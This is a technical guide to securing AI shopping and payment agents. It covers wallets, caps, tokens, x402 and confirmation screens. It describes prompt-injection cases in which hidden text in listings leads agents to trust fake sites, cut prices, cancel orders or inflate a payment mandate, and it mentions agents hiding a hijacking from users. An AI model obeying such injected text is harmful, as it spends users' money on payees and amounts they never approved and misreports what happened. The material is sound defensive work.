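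The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models to treat the fake site's address as the official one. The site had no payment content, so Zscaler tested only whether the 26 models identified it as genuine. None did when the official site was also provided. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. This is a good reason for a payment system to look up the payee in a trusted directory instead of asking the model whether a site seems genuine.

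Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a controlled attack on a live system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI attacked the machine's agent with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find injection weaknesses. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of one item to 50 cents, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. The target in this case was the seller's agent, which evidently had the power to set prices and cancel orders, so deceiving the model was enough to do both.

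### Separating the text from the payment

The most dependable defenses let the model propose a purchase but leave the decision to software that outside text can't influence. Suppose a user asks for one latte with less sugar from WeStore, for no more than 35 yuan. Protecting this purchase takes four steps.

The software labels each piece of information with its source: the user, the platform's records, the shop or a stranger's review. The label must stay with the information when it is copied, so a phrase the model copies from a review into the order is still labeled as a stranger's text.

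Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, connect this to a rule from 1970s computer security that a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorize sensitive actions by itself. They also point out weaknesses. A user may paste in hostile text, which is then labeled as the user's. One existing design treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a builder should make untrusted the default instead. And software that monitors only the tools' inputs and outputs can't track how the model turned a review into a payment detail, so it is safest to treat anything the model writes after reading outside text as untrusted.

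Software has to enforce the labels, because if they are only a hint to the model, an attacker can get the model to ignore them. Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks on "spotlighting", a method that marks outside text for the model, succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

**2. The model plans before it reads untrusted text.** It writes the steps from the user's request alone: open WeStore, get the menu, select a latte, reduce the sugar, create the order and request payment. The software then locks the plan, so the menu can supply a price or a product number but can't add a step that buys a membership.

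In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, the model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a separate interpreter runs it. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the interpreter checks each tool call against the origin of its data and the context, so it doesn't need to recognize hostile wording.

Some purchases depend on what the agent finds. In an example from *SecPO* (2026), a user wants the agent to check the rating of the shoes they bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, buy a different pair for no more than $100. A fixed plan can handle this because code can compare the numbers, but it can't handle "do whatever the café's message asks", where the untrusted text determines the action. The usual solution is to ask the user, but people who get too many of these requests stop reading them. Narisetty and colleagues regard this as the deepest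 open problem in the field.

**3. The payment step should receive only typed fields and fixed identifiers.** A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a whole number or a code from a list. For the latte, the payment step needs the shop's number, the product's number, the quantity and the amount, but no free text. The platform's registry supplies WeStore's number and payee account, so neither the model nor the shop's reply can introduce a new account.

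Zscaler's fake license shows that a structured format doesn't make the information true, so the builder also has to control who may fill in each field. A structured format can also protect the choice of product. If the user wants the cheapest latte, ordinary code can sort the menu by price without showing the model any descriptions. If the user wants something "not too sweet", a model without access to tools can read each description and return only "low", "medium" or "high". A dishonest shop could still get its syrupy drink marked "low", but it couldn't use the description to start a payment.

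**4. Ordinary code checks the amount and payee.** Just before the payment, a program confirms that the payee account belongs to WeStore, that the quantity is one, and that the total equals the item's price plus any disclosed fees and doesn't exceed 35 yuan. The program must run before every payment, the model must not be able to change it, and it should be short enough for a person to review completely. If a check fails, the program stops the payment. It shouldn't ask the model whether the difference is acceptable, because the text that caused the difference may also have influenced the model.

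These checks would block a $3 license fee, a 45-yuan latte and a payment to a fake WeStore, but not a 34-yuan latte that a manipulative description had pushed ahead of a 22-yuan one from the same shop, because the payee is correct and the price is within the limit. The agent can make such results less likely by collecting several offers before comparing them, shuffling their order and using only the platform's own ratings.

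### Protection and lost usefulness

Many tests of these defenses use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks for tool-using agents and 629 security cases. Narisetty and colleagues collected developers' reported results and ran their own test of Progent, a design that checks each tool call against rules about allowed tools and inputs.

| Design and test | Successful attacks, without → with defense | Tasks completed, without → with defense |
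|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, developers' test | none with the defense, within the attacks it is designed to stop | 84% → 77% |
| Progent, developers' test | 39.9% → 1.0% | not given |
| Progent, retest, average of three applications | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |
| Progent, retest, banking only | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |

Using CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by seven percentage points and required about 2.8 times as much model input and 2.7 times as much output. Its developers also found that it can leak information indirectly, for instance through whether the program runs into an error. It isn't designed to stop text that misleads the user without triggering an action, such as a false summary of a shop's reviews.

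The banking results from the Progent retest are the most relevant to payments. Progent stopped nine tenths of the attacks that succeeded without it and did not reduce the number of completed tasks, although the small model in the test, Qwen2.5-7B, completed only a third of the tasks with or without the defense. The loss of usefulness came from the other two applications, office work and the messaging service Slack, where completed tasks fell by about half. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the rules and revised them during the task. A coffee order could use rules that a developer writes once, which should require far fewer model calls.

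These figures come from attacks that the researchers prepared in advance, but a real attacker can adapt to the defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to twelve published defenses that rely on training the model, instructing it or detecting hostile text. Most of these defenses had almost no successful attacks in their original tests, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues adapted an attack to Progent by presenting the hostile action as already approved, and it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time on average.

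This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The retest covered eight user tasks per application, and the adapted attack's gentler wording may have made it less persuasive to the agent. The researchers also work for a company that develops agent security tools, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

### Attack rates of current models

Developers report injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent for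 Opus 4.8.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached more than 97 percent accuracy on several tests of indirect injection and failed against 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. The direct-injection result is less relevant to shopping because a hostile listing is an indirect injection.

Gray Swan has since published independent figures for newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the most resistant, with Anthropic's models close behind. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

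A builder can't choose a model just by comparing published security scores, because the tests differ. VentureBeat warns against comparing Anthropic's figure of 31.5 percent for an earlier browser agent with another developer's score of 0.963. Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts that succeeded when the attacker adapted to the agent, while the other score measures robustness against known attacks.

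Attackers are also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where the attackers' success rate rose from 4.7 percent after one attempt to 33.6 percent after ten and 63.0 percent after a hundred. A hostile listing gets another attempt each time an agent reads it, so even if it succeeded only 1 percent of the time, it would steer 1,000 of every 100,000 agents. Anthropic wrote about an earlier browser agent that a 1 percent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

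*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. Safety filters designed for chat often missed hostile text in the agent's surroundings. Stricter instructions to the model helped more than any other single defense tested, but their effect on usefulness varied by model.

Users can't be expected to notice every successful attack either. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They had to hijack the agent and hide the hijacking from the user, and every model proved vulnerable. An agent's statement that an order went normally is therefore poor evidence that it did.

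### Whether to assume that injection will succeed

AP2 "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and requires everyone who uses the protocol to treat all models and agents as potential attackers. *SecPO* and GPT-Red instead try to prevent injection through training, and their results suggest that this doesn't have to make a model less useful. A Qwen model with *SecPO*'s training completed 43 of 60 tasks on the AgentDyn benchmark, the same number as the model without that training, and *SecPO* reports that far fewer attacks succeeded.

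AP2's assumption is right for a payment protocol. A shop or payment company that receives an order through AP2 can't choose the model behind it, and Gray Swan's results range from 2.3 to 94.3 percent. Even the best result is an average over tests and doesn't guarantee that a new attack will fail.

AP2 acknowledges that injection may lead an agent to select a malicious product, and relies on the limits in the mandate to contain the loss. If a user allows 800 yuan for running shoes, injected text in a listing can still lead the agent to spend all 800 on a bad pair, and the protocol would treat the purchase as valid. Preventing this requires a model that resists the injected text, or a selection process that never shows the text to the model.

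A builder who controls the whole system should design the payment step as if an attacker had already taken over the model, then choose the available model most resistant to manipulation, to reduce bad purchases that the limits still allow. The choice of model matters more when more money is at stake. With a 35-yuan limit on coffee, the checks in code keep each loss small. For an agent that can spend 8,000 yuan on a flight, a 2 percent chance of choosing a dishonest seller is too high, even if every payment passes the checks.

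## Setting spending limits and permissions

An agent that makes one bad payment can make the same one again before anyone notices. Checks on each order don't prevent this if the first payment passed them. A spending limit reduces the damage because it restricts the total spent, whether or not the fraud or error is detected.

### Calculating the largest loss

Suppose a user gives an agent its own balance of 300 yuan and a cap of 100 yuan a day. The agent then starts buying worthless things, and the user discovers this after four days. The cap would allow 400 yuan, but the balance runs out first, so the loss is at most

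min(300, 4 × 100) = 300 yuan.

If the wallet automatically refills the balance from the user's main account, the loss can reach 400 yuan. The difference grows the longer the problem goes unnoticed. A user who checks the account only every 30 days could lose 3,000 yuan with automatic top-up, but still only 300 without it.

More generally, if the balance is *B*, the top-ups before discovery add up to *T*, the daily cap is *C* and the problem lasts *D* days, then

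loss ≤ min(*B* + *T*, *C* × *D*).

A wallet can offer automatic top-up with a known maximum loss if it also limits *T*. With a single refill of 50 yuan, the four-day loss is at most 350 yuan.

The formula is correct only if the wallet counts days and payments properly. If the cap resets at midnight and the trouble starts at noon on Monday, the next 96 hours fall on five calendar dates, so the loss with unlimited top-up can reach 500 yuan. A rolling cap, which counts everything spent in the previous 24 hours, limits the loss to 400 yuan.

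Simultaneous payments can also exceed a daily cap. Suppose the cap is 100 yuan and the agent has spent 60. If two payments of 40 yuan arrive together, the wallet may check each against the 60 yuan total and approve both, which brings the day's spending to 140 yuan. To prevent this, the wallet has to reserve the money for one payment before it checks the next. The cap should also cover all of a user's agents, since four agents with separate caps of 100 yuan can spend 400 yuan in a day.

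### What each limit stops

The table applies the main limits to an agent that buys coffee.

| Limit | Example | Who should enforce it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate balance | 300 yuan, no automatic top-up | Wallet operator | Any loss up to 300 yuan |
| Cap per payment | 35 yuan | Wallet operator or card issuer | Many small payments |
| Cap per day | 100 yuan | Wallet operator or card issuer | A slow drain over several days |
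| Allowed payees | WeStore and two other cafés | Payment company, from its own registry | A bad order from an allowed shop |
| Allowed categories | Cafés | Payment company or card issuer | A dishonest shop registered as a café |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | Issuer of the card or token | Any bad payment before 6 p.m. |
| Number of uses | One | Issuer of the card or token | One bad payment |

In each case, a company that can refuse to move the money enforces the limit. The agent's developer should also check the limits to catch mistakes early, but this won't stop a thief who copies the payment credentials, because the thief can use them without running the developer's code. The shop is a poor choice to enforce the limit because it profits when a payment over the limit goes through.

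A list of allowed payees can stop payments that a cap would let through. The fake software license in Zscaler's report cost $3, or about 20 yuan, which is under a cap of 35 yuan. A list containing only three cafés would have blocked it. But the agent can't buy from a new café until the user adds it to the list. The user should do this in the wallet, because an agent allowed to add payees could add a fraudulent one.

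Restricting an agent to certain merchant categories is more convenient than listing allowed payees, but it is weaker because a shop's category depends on how the shop registered. If a payee list includes a delivery marketplace, the agent can also buy from every café that sells through it.

### Why a limit in the prompt isn't enough

A developer can write "never spend more than 100 yuan a day" in the agent's instructions, but this doesn't limit what the agent can spend. Text in a product listing may lead the model to make an exception. The model may also add up the day's payments incorrectly, or have no record of payments it made in another conversation. In each case, the payment company doesn't receive the instruction, so it processes the payment as usual.

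Stating the spending limit in the agent's prompt is still worthwhile, because it makes the agent less likely to propose a purchase that the wallet will refuse. A limit in a settings file is no safer than one in the prompt if the agent can edit the file, as an agent with broad access to the user's computer often can. Only the user should be able to raise a limit, from a screen that the agent can't operate. The wallet could also apply reductions immediately but delay increases by an hour or so, which would give users time to reconsider an increase that a scammer has talked them into.

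### How small payments escape a cap

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. The next table shows how many equal payments the coffee buyer's agent could make if its only other limit were the daily cap or the balance.

| Size of each payment | Within a daily cap of 100 yuan | Within a balance of 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 35 yuan | 2 | 8 |
| 5 yuan | 20 | 60 |
| 0.10 yuan | 1,000 | 3,000 |

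An agent that pays for tools and data might plausibly be charged 0.10 yuan per call. If it got stuck in a loop and made one call per second, it would empty a 300-yuan balance in 50 minutes. A 35-yuan cap on each payment would not stop the loop, but a daily cap of 100 yuan would stop it after about 17 minutes.

Limiting the number of payments helps most when each payment is small. Five payments a day at 0.10 yuan each total 0.50 yuan. When payments are large, the daily spending cap matters more, since five payments of 35 yuan would total 175 yuan.

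Wallets are also most likely to skip the user's confirmation for small payments. If a wallet skips confirmation below 5 yuan, a dishonest service can charge 4.99 yuan repeatedly. The wallet should add up the unconfirmed payments and ask for confirmation when the total reaches a set limit, such as 20 yuan.

Each payment for a 30-yuan monthly subscription stays under the 35-yuan cap, but the subscription costs 360 yuan a year. An agent should need separate permission to start a subscription, and that permission should set a maximum price, a number of renewals and an end date. The wallet can then compare the total cost with the user's limit before the first payment.

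### WeChat Pay's AI card

WeChat Pay launched a separate card for agents on June 17, 2026. According to DoNews's *微信支付AI专属卡发布，实现从智能推荐到下单支付的自动化消费* (2026), the agent can spend only the card's balance and has no access to the user's main WeChat Pay account. The user decides how much to put on the card and can add or withdraw money at any time. WorkBuddy, Tencent's desktop assistant, was the first agent to support the card and could use it to pay for services from the delivery company Meituan.

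WeChat promised in its announcement of the card that the AI can't spend money on any order without the user's final confirmation. Caixin's *微信支付打通AI智能体 餐饮团购交易闭环* (2026) adds that WeChat takes the money only after the user confirms on their phone. Some descriptions of the card still make it sound as if the agent can pay without asking. WeChat advertised "automated" spending in the same announcement, and DoNews used the word in its headline.

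WeChat Pay repeated the rule on August 31, when it extended the card to two more agent programs, DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw. According to 凤凰网's *微信支付AI专属卡接入DeepSeek Harness和OpenClaw* (2026), the user installs a plug-in with one command, links the card at the first payment, and must then confirm each later payment on the phone. The agent can therefore find the product and place the order, but the user must give the final approval. These are WeChat's own statements of its policy, so they don't show how reliably the software follows it.

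The balance is still useful even though the user confirms every payment, because people sometimes approve payments they haven't read. If a user with 300 yuan on the card approves a series of bad orders, they lose at most 300 yuan. An agent that takes over the user's computer can't add to the balance as long as it can't operate the phone.

The card may not protect people who make purchases through WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei. A June blog analysis, *The Five Layers of Constraint on WeChat's Xiaowei*, noted that the card did not connect to Xiaowei, and the August announcement named only WorkBuddy, QClaw, DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw.

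The card's use is also shifting toward small purchases. By the end of August, agents in DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw could use it to pay for more than 700 skills in Tencent's SkillHub. Confirming each payment on a phone is reasonable for a lunch order but a nuisance if the agent calls a paid skill fifty times during one task. If WeChat relaxes the confirmation rule for such calls, users will depend much more on the balance and any caps they have set.

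### Alipay's AI Wallet

Alipay relies more on the user's approval than on a separate balance. Alipay (2026) states in an April press release that its payment service for OpenClaw-type agents requires an identity check before first use and the user's authorization for each payment. Chen reports in *China’s Alipay Launches World's First Personal AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping* that users of the AI Wallet, which followed in May, can authorize agents' tasks before and during payment and look up the transactions afterward.

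These controls help a user notice a bad payment, but Alipay's announcements give no figure for a cap per payment or per day. *The Five Layers* also claims that Ah Bao pays directly from the user's main account, and that the safeguards are manual confirmation and a promise of compensation. If that is right, a user who approves a series of bad orders could lose far more than the balance of a WeChat card before receiving any compensation. An assessor should check which caps the live wallet offers and whether they apply to the combined spending of all the user's agents.

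Alipay+, which serves partner wallets, by contrast advertises background payments without "manual confirmation for every small transaction", within the user's spending and budget controls (*Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*). The budget is the main protection against loss on those payments, so the partner wallet has to enforce it strictly and count small payments toward it.

### Cards and tokens for a single task

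A separate balance works well for small purchases such as coffee but poorly for large ones such as flights. To buy a ticket for 8,000 yuan, the user has to load 8,000 yuan, and a deceived agent could then spend it all elsewhere. A scoped payment token avoids this by replacing the card or account details with a credential that works only for a stated amount, payee or time. The user can then authorize the agent to pay only one airline, up to 8,000 yuan, and only today.

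Payment companies have begun selling single-use payment credentials to businesses. UQPAY (2026) offers a virtual card for agents that becomes invalid after one authorization. Lianlian DigiTech (2026) offers a business card that lets an agent pay with single-use tokens through Visa's system for agent payments, without seeing the real card number. A shop can't reuse one of these tokens after the purchase, but the agent may still buy the wrong thing with it.

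Single-use cards also cause practical problems. A shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge for each separately, and the second charge would fail. A refund may also arrive after the card has expired, so the issuer has to keep a record of which account the card belonged to.

Other cards allow more payments but restrict where they can go. A business can limit its Sunrate card by merchant category, amount, currency, geography and validity period (Sunrate, 2026). Visa offers similar controls through card issuers, which apply them before authorizing a payment. Checking the recipient is harder. IT之家's *Visa 发布三项商业支付能力* reports that eligible issuers could already use the amount and category controls in October 2026. According to the same article, a tool for confirming that money goes to the intended supplier was still in a pilot, with general release planned for 2027.

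In Sunrate's design, an agent in an authorized workflow can create cards and set their parameters itself. If each card has a limit of 500 yuan and the agent can create twenty, it can spend up to 10,000 yuan in total. The business therefore needs to set a total budget and a maximum number of open cards that the agent can't change.

Checkout protocols can attach the same kinds of limits to a purchase. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025, the request for a payment token includes an allowance that sets a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. AP2's open mandates also set limits in advance.

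Mastercard's Agent Pay requires explicit authorization before an agent can complete a purchase. In November, Tencent's cross-border payment business agreed to explore using Agent Pay with Mastercard, according to IT之家's *腾讯 TenPay Global 与万事达卡签署合作备忘录，入境扫码支付、汇款与智能体支付同步推进* (2026). However, explicit authorization does not ensure a tight spending limit. A user can authorize an agent to spend 50,000 yuan anywhere, and the payment network would then accept a bad purchase as authorized.

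### Paying per request with x402

Some services charge an agent for each request, which makes individual approval impractical. x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025, handles such charges in four steps:

1. The agent requests something from a web server, such as a page of data.
2. The server replies with HTTP status code 402, which means "Payment Required", and gives a price and a payment address.
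3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to a currency such as the dollar.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached, and the server delivers the data once it has verified the payment.

The signature usually fixes the recipient, the amount and the period in which the payment is valid, and includes a number that works only once. The server therefore can't charge more than the wallet signed for or collect the same payment twice. But the server chooses the price and the address, and nothing in this exchange tracks what the agent has already spent, so the wallet has to check all three.

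If a wallet accepts charges of up to $0.10 per request, a service that normally charges $0.01 can raise its price to $0.10 without exceeding the cap. A task with 1,000 requests would then cost $100 instead of $10. The wallet can prevent this by enforcing a budget for the task, such as $12, and by stopping payments when the price rises above the one the user first accepted.

If the agent can read the signing key, it can sign a payment without going through the code that checks the spending limits. It is safer to keep the key in a separate signing service that checks the payee, the price and the running total, and returns only a signature. Or a wallet built as a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, can enforce the limits itself. Either way, the wallet should hold only a small balance, because the protocol has no built-in way to reverse a payment.

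Alipay has a slower version of payment by request. The Paypers describes a paid web search skill from the company Bocha in which the agent identifies the fee, waits for the user to confirm, pays and then returns the results. This prevents a loop from draining the account unnoticed, but the user has to be present whenever the agent needs a paid search.

### Separating orders, refunds and transfers

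The limits described so far protect the buyer, but a shop can also lose money through an agent. CloudBase's *Integrate WeChat Pay Skill* gives shops seven ready-made operations. Three create, look up and close orders, two issue and look up refunds, and two send and look up transfers from the shop to a user. All seven run through one cloud function and use the same merchant credentials.

This is convenient, but it lets an agent that sells coffee send out the shop's money. A refund can't exceed the order's total, so the agent would have to wrongly refund 200 coffees at 25 yuan each to cost the shop 5,000 yuan. A transfer isn't limited by an earlier order and can be for up to 2,000 yuan, so three transfers can cost the shop 6,000 yuan. The recipient has to confirm receipt in WeChat, but that doesn't protect the shop if the recipient is the thief.

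A shop that never pays its customers should leave WeChat Pay's merchant transfer feature switched off and delete the transfer code from the cloud function. Removing only the declaration hides the transfer function from the model, but other software may still be able to call it. A shop that makes transfers, such as prize payouts, should handle them in a separate service with its own credentials, a small balance and a list of approved recipients.

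Refunds also need their own permission, because the customer who requests one benefits from it. The shop's server should check whose order it is and apply a daily limit to automatic refunds, with an employee deciding on any above the limit. The model can still collect the customer's reason and look up the order, since neither requires permission to move money.

The guide also includes rules for using the functions, such as confirming that an order is paid before refunding it, never making up an order number, and never running payment functions at the same time. If these rules appear only in the skill's instructions, they have the same weakness as a spending limit in a prompt. The server has to check the order's status and number itself, and lock the order while it processes a payment or refund.

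The most important check is that the payment amount comes from the shop's own database. CloudBase warns that a real shop must do this, although its demonstration accepts the amount from the app on the user's phone. The undated template also starts the payment inside the function that creates the order, which WeChat's rule of July 3 no longer permits, so a builder has to change that part before using the template.

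### Revoking permission during a payment

When users discover a problem, they should be able to revoke the agent's permission directly in the wallet. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because the agent itself may have failed. Alipay promises in a press release that users can modify or cancel an order "at any point with a single command", but doesn't explain what happens if the money has already moved.

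Revocation reliably stops only payments that the payment company has not yet approved. CloudBase's guide shows how this works for a WeChat order. A shop can close an unpaid order, but once the customer has paid, it can only issue a refund. Suppose the user revokes permission at 10:00, when the agent has three coffee orders open:

- The first order is unpaid. The payment company refuses any later attempt to pay, and the shop closes the order.
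- WeChat has already taken the money for the second. Revocation doesn't bring it back, so the user has to ask for a refund.
- The third payment is still in progress. It may succeed or fail, and neither the agent nor the user should assume a result until the payment company reports one.

For the first case to work reliably, the payment company has to check the permission when it takes the money. If it checks only when the shop creates the order, an old order can still go through after 10:00. The shop should also look up the order again after trying to close it, since the payment might have succeeded just before.

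A shop may collect the money for a card payment days after the issuer authorized it, so canceling the card doesn't necessarily cancel that payment. A signed x402 payment can remain usable until it expires, even if the agent has lost access to the wallet. The owner may be able to cancel it on the blockchain or move the money out of the wallet, but the server can submit the payment before that happens. Short expiry times reduce this risk.

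Payments in progress can also make the loss larger than calculated. If the agent has spent 90 yuan under a cap of 100 and has another 40 yuan in progress, a wallet that counts only completed payments will show 10 yuan remaining, although the total may soon reach 130. A wallet that reserves money at approval would have refused the 40 yuan payment. It should release a reservation only after the payment company confirms that the payment failed, because a payment in progress may still go through after the agent's permission is revoked.

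## Designing the confirmation

A wallet that enforces a limit of 35 yuan will still pay 30 yuan for the wrong latte. Often only the user can tell that the order is wrong, so the user needs a chance to approve or reject the payment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for an approval to offer protection. An attacker who has taken over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat fails the first condition, because the agent writes the question and can access the channel where the answer arrives. A one-time code fails the second condition if it isn't tied to a particular purchase.

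### What the screen has to show

Suppose the user asked for one WeStore latte with less sugar, for no more than 35 yuan. Before the payment, the screen should show five things:

- **Payee:** the registered name of whoever receives the money, taken from the payment company's records. If the order goes through a marketplace, the screen should name the café as well.
- **Item:** the product, quantity and options, and the branch or delivery address.
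- **Total:** the full amount, including delivery and other fees. If the user is approving a future purchase, this is the most that the agent can spend.
- **Recurrence:** whether this is a single payment. For a subscription, the screen should give the price, the interval and the end date.
- **Departures from the request:** for example, "You asked for less sugar. This order has full sugar."

The last item is the hardest, because the software needs a reliable record of the request. Code can compare a total of 42 yuan with a limit of 35, but it can't check whether a drink is "not too sweet". In that case the screen can quote the user's request above the order so the user can compare them. The quote should be copied directly from the user's message, because a deceived model could reword the request to match the wrong order.

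It also helps to show whether the user can undo the purchase. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends this for permission prompts in general. A hotel room with free cancellation until 6 p.m. needs less thought than one with no refund.

Users also need a way to correct an order, not just approve or reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval screens that let people edit an action before approving it, so someone who sees ten lattes could change the number to one. The shop then has to price the edited order again, and the user has to see the new total before paying. The confirmation should come after the shop has fixed the final price, because an approval given at the menu stage can't cover a delivery fee that appears later.

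### Who draws the screen

In AP2, the user confirms on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. It shows the user what they are approving and records the approval. The seller shouldn't control the screen either, since a dishonest seller could display one price and charge another.

To measure how much the source of the displayed text matters, Kodathala and colleagues presented deceptive actions both in the agent's own description and on a card that trusted code built from the action's actual data. With a simulated approver that compared the screen with the task, the deception succeeded 54 percent of the time with the description and 3 percent with the card. Fifteen current language models, also tested as approvers, caught 30 percent of the attacks when they read the description and 98 percent when they read the card. When the agent left an extra recipient out of its description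 of an email, all 15 models approved the email after reading the description but refused it after reading the card.

The study included no human approvers, so it shows that the confirmation card contains the information someone needs to refuse, but not that a tired person would read it. The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

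Trusted code still has to display some text from the seller, such as the product's name. A shop could call its drink "Latte, free today" to distract from the price. The screen should therefore show the name as plain text in a short field of its own, away from the amount and the payee. If the agent's explanation appears at all, it should be in a box marked as unverified.

Many wallets could use a passkey, a key on the user's device that signs an approval after a fingerprint or face scan. This doesn't replace any of the measures above, because the device doesn't display what it signs and the user still depends on the page for that information.

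The agent must also be unable to confirm a payment itself. An assistant that works through simulated taps, as ByteDance's Doubao does, could in principle confirm its own purchase unless the payment screen rejects such taps or requires a password or fingerprint. Aviv and colleagues point out that a tool server can also display a prompt that resembles AP2's approval screen but leaves no record in AP2. A wallet can make such imitation harder by confirming payments only in its own app, never in the chat.

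### Linking the approval to the amount and payee

European payment rules set a useful minimum called dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues summarize it, the code that authenticates a remote payment must be specific to one amount and one payee. The payer must see both while authenticating, and changing either invalidates the code. If the user approves 30 yuan for WeStore, that approval no longer works if the shop raises the price to 45 yuan or someone replaces WeStore's account with another.

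Some payment systems outside Europe also show the user the payee and the amount. In Alipay+'s *Payment capability*, the documentation for mini programs in its partner wallets, the user confirms both on a checkout page that belongs to the wallet. In Tencent Cloud's software for building super apps, the host app checks the order number and signature before it displays the payment confirmation. The shop does not control the final screen in either design, though neither description covers WeChat's own cashier.

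When an agent makes a payment, the user's approval should cover the whole order, not only the amount and payee as under the European rule. A payment of 30 yuan to WeStore satisfies that rule even if the latte has full sugar or goes to the wrong branch. Kodathala and colleagues built a design in which a separate gateway stores the complete action, generates the confirmation card from it and, after approval, executes only the stored version.

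Existing agent software often doesn't ensure that the action an agent takes is the one the user approved. Researchers audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run agents and their tools, and could test for this in eight. In four of those, the action could change after the user approved it.

### WeChat's change of July 2026

In WeChat's June flow, the user's tap on "confirm payment" went through the model, which then called the payment function. The model could have misread the tap, or called the function when the user had only asked about the price.

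Since July 3, WeChat has required shops to make the payment call from a card or from a mini program page that the agent hands over to, according to its change log. The rule covers 20 calls in all, including those for choosing an address, scanning a code and opening the settings. WeChat gives no reason for the change.

The model can still create an order and have a card displayed, but it can't call a function that opens the cashier. A tap on the card can now trigger the payment call directly, without going through a language model. If hostile text in a listing leads the model to try to pay at once, the model can only show the user a card or a page.

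The strength of this protection depends on whether the payment call requires a tap. According to WeChat's list of supported APIs, a card can share a message only in response to a tap, but the change log contains no such condition for payments. If a page can make the payment call as soon as it opens, the model could still bring up the cashier by sending the user to that page. Builders should test on a phone whether the call works without a tap.

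The July entry also lets a function's result specify the next function to run. A shop can use this to check its stock and then create the order without waiting for the user. A chain of these calls can't include the payment call, but it could create several unwanted orders, each with its own card.

The shop's developer still writes both the card and the page, so the price they show may differ from the one requested from WeChat Pay. The cashier is still the only screen in the process that neither the model nor the shop controls. If it shows only the payee and the amount, the user can catch a wrong price but not a wrong branch.

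Published accounts of Xiaowei fit this division of work. Huxiu's *微信，静悄悄地AI化* (2026) describes a test in which a newspaper reporter asked for a cold drink without sugar and chose from several suggestions. Meituan's delivery mini program then opened with the shop, temperature and sugar level filled in, and stopped at the payment page. According to the same article, Martin Lau of Tencent said in August that the prototype could already run complex tasks and that Tencent had deliberately made it ask for confirmation at each step.

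Other kinds of action get different checks. 鉅亨網's *微信AI來了！微信迎史上最大更新* (2026) reports that users had to type a password when Xiaowei prepared a transfer to a friend, and that Xiaowei asked again before sending a message. Leikeji's *WeChat's AI assistant Xiao Wei debuts* reports that all payments, transfers and messages require manual confirmation. These reports cover the intended behavior and a few trials, so they can't show how often the confirmation fails.

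### A $50 camera with an $80 ceiling

A screen can display every fact and still mislead the user. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants one camera for no more than $50 and won't be present when the agent buys it. The agent therefore needs an open mandate, with limits set in advance. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The merchant writes in its catalog that a $50 purchase may require authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
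2. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
3. The shopping agent copies the range into the mandate, which now has a ceiling of $80. Because the tool named no payee, the agent adds no restriction on who can receive the money.
4. A second agent should flag both departures from the request. An earlier change to its prompt has weakened that rule, so it accepts the merchant's explanation.
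5. The screen describes a camera expected to cost $50 and presents the higher ceiling and the open payee as headroom for the checkout. The user sees no warning and approves.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

The user pays $30 over the limit, even though every signature is valid. The mandate would also have allowed payment to someone other than this merchant. The table compares a bad and a good way to present the same proposal on screen.

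| | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | "Camera, about $50" | "One camera, bought later without asking you again" |
| Amount | "$50–$80, includes checkout headroom" | "Up to $80.00. Your limit is $50.00." |
| Payee | "Confirmed at checkout" | "No payee set. Anyone could receive this money." |
| Recurrence | Not shown | "One payment, no renewal" |
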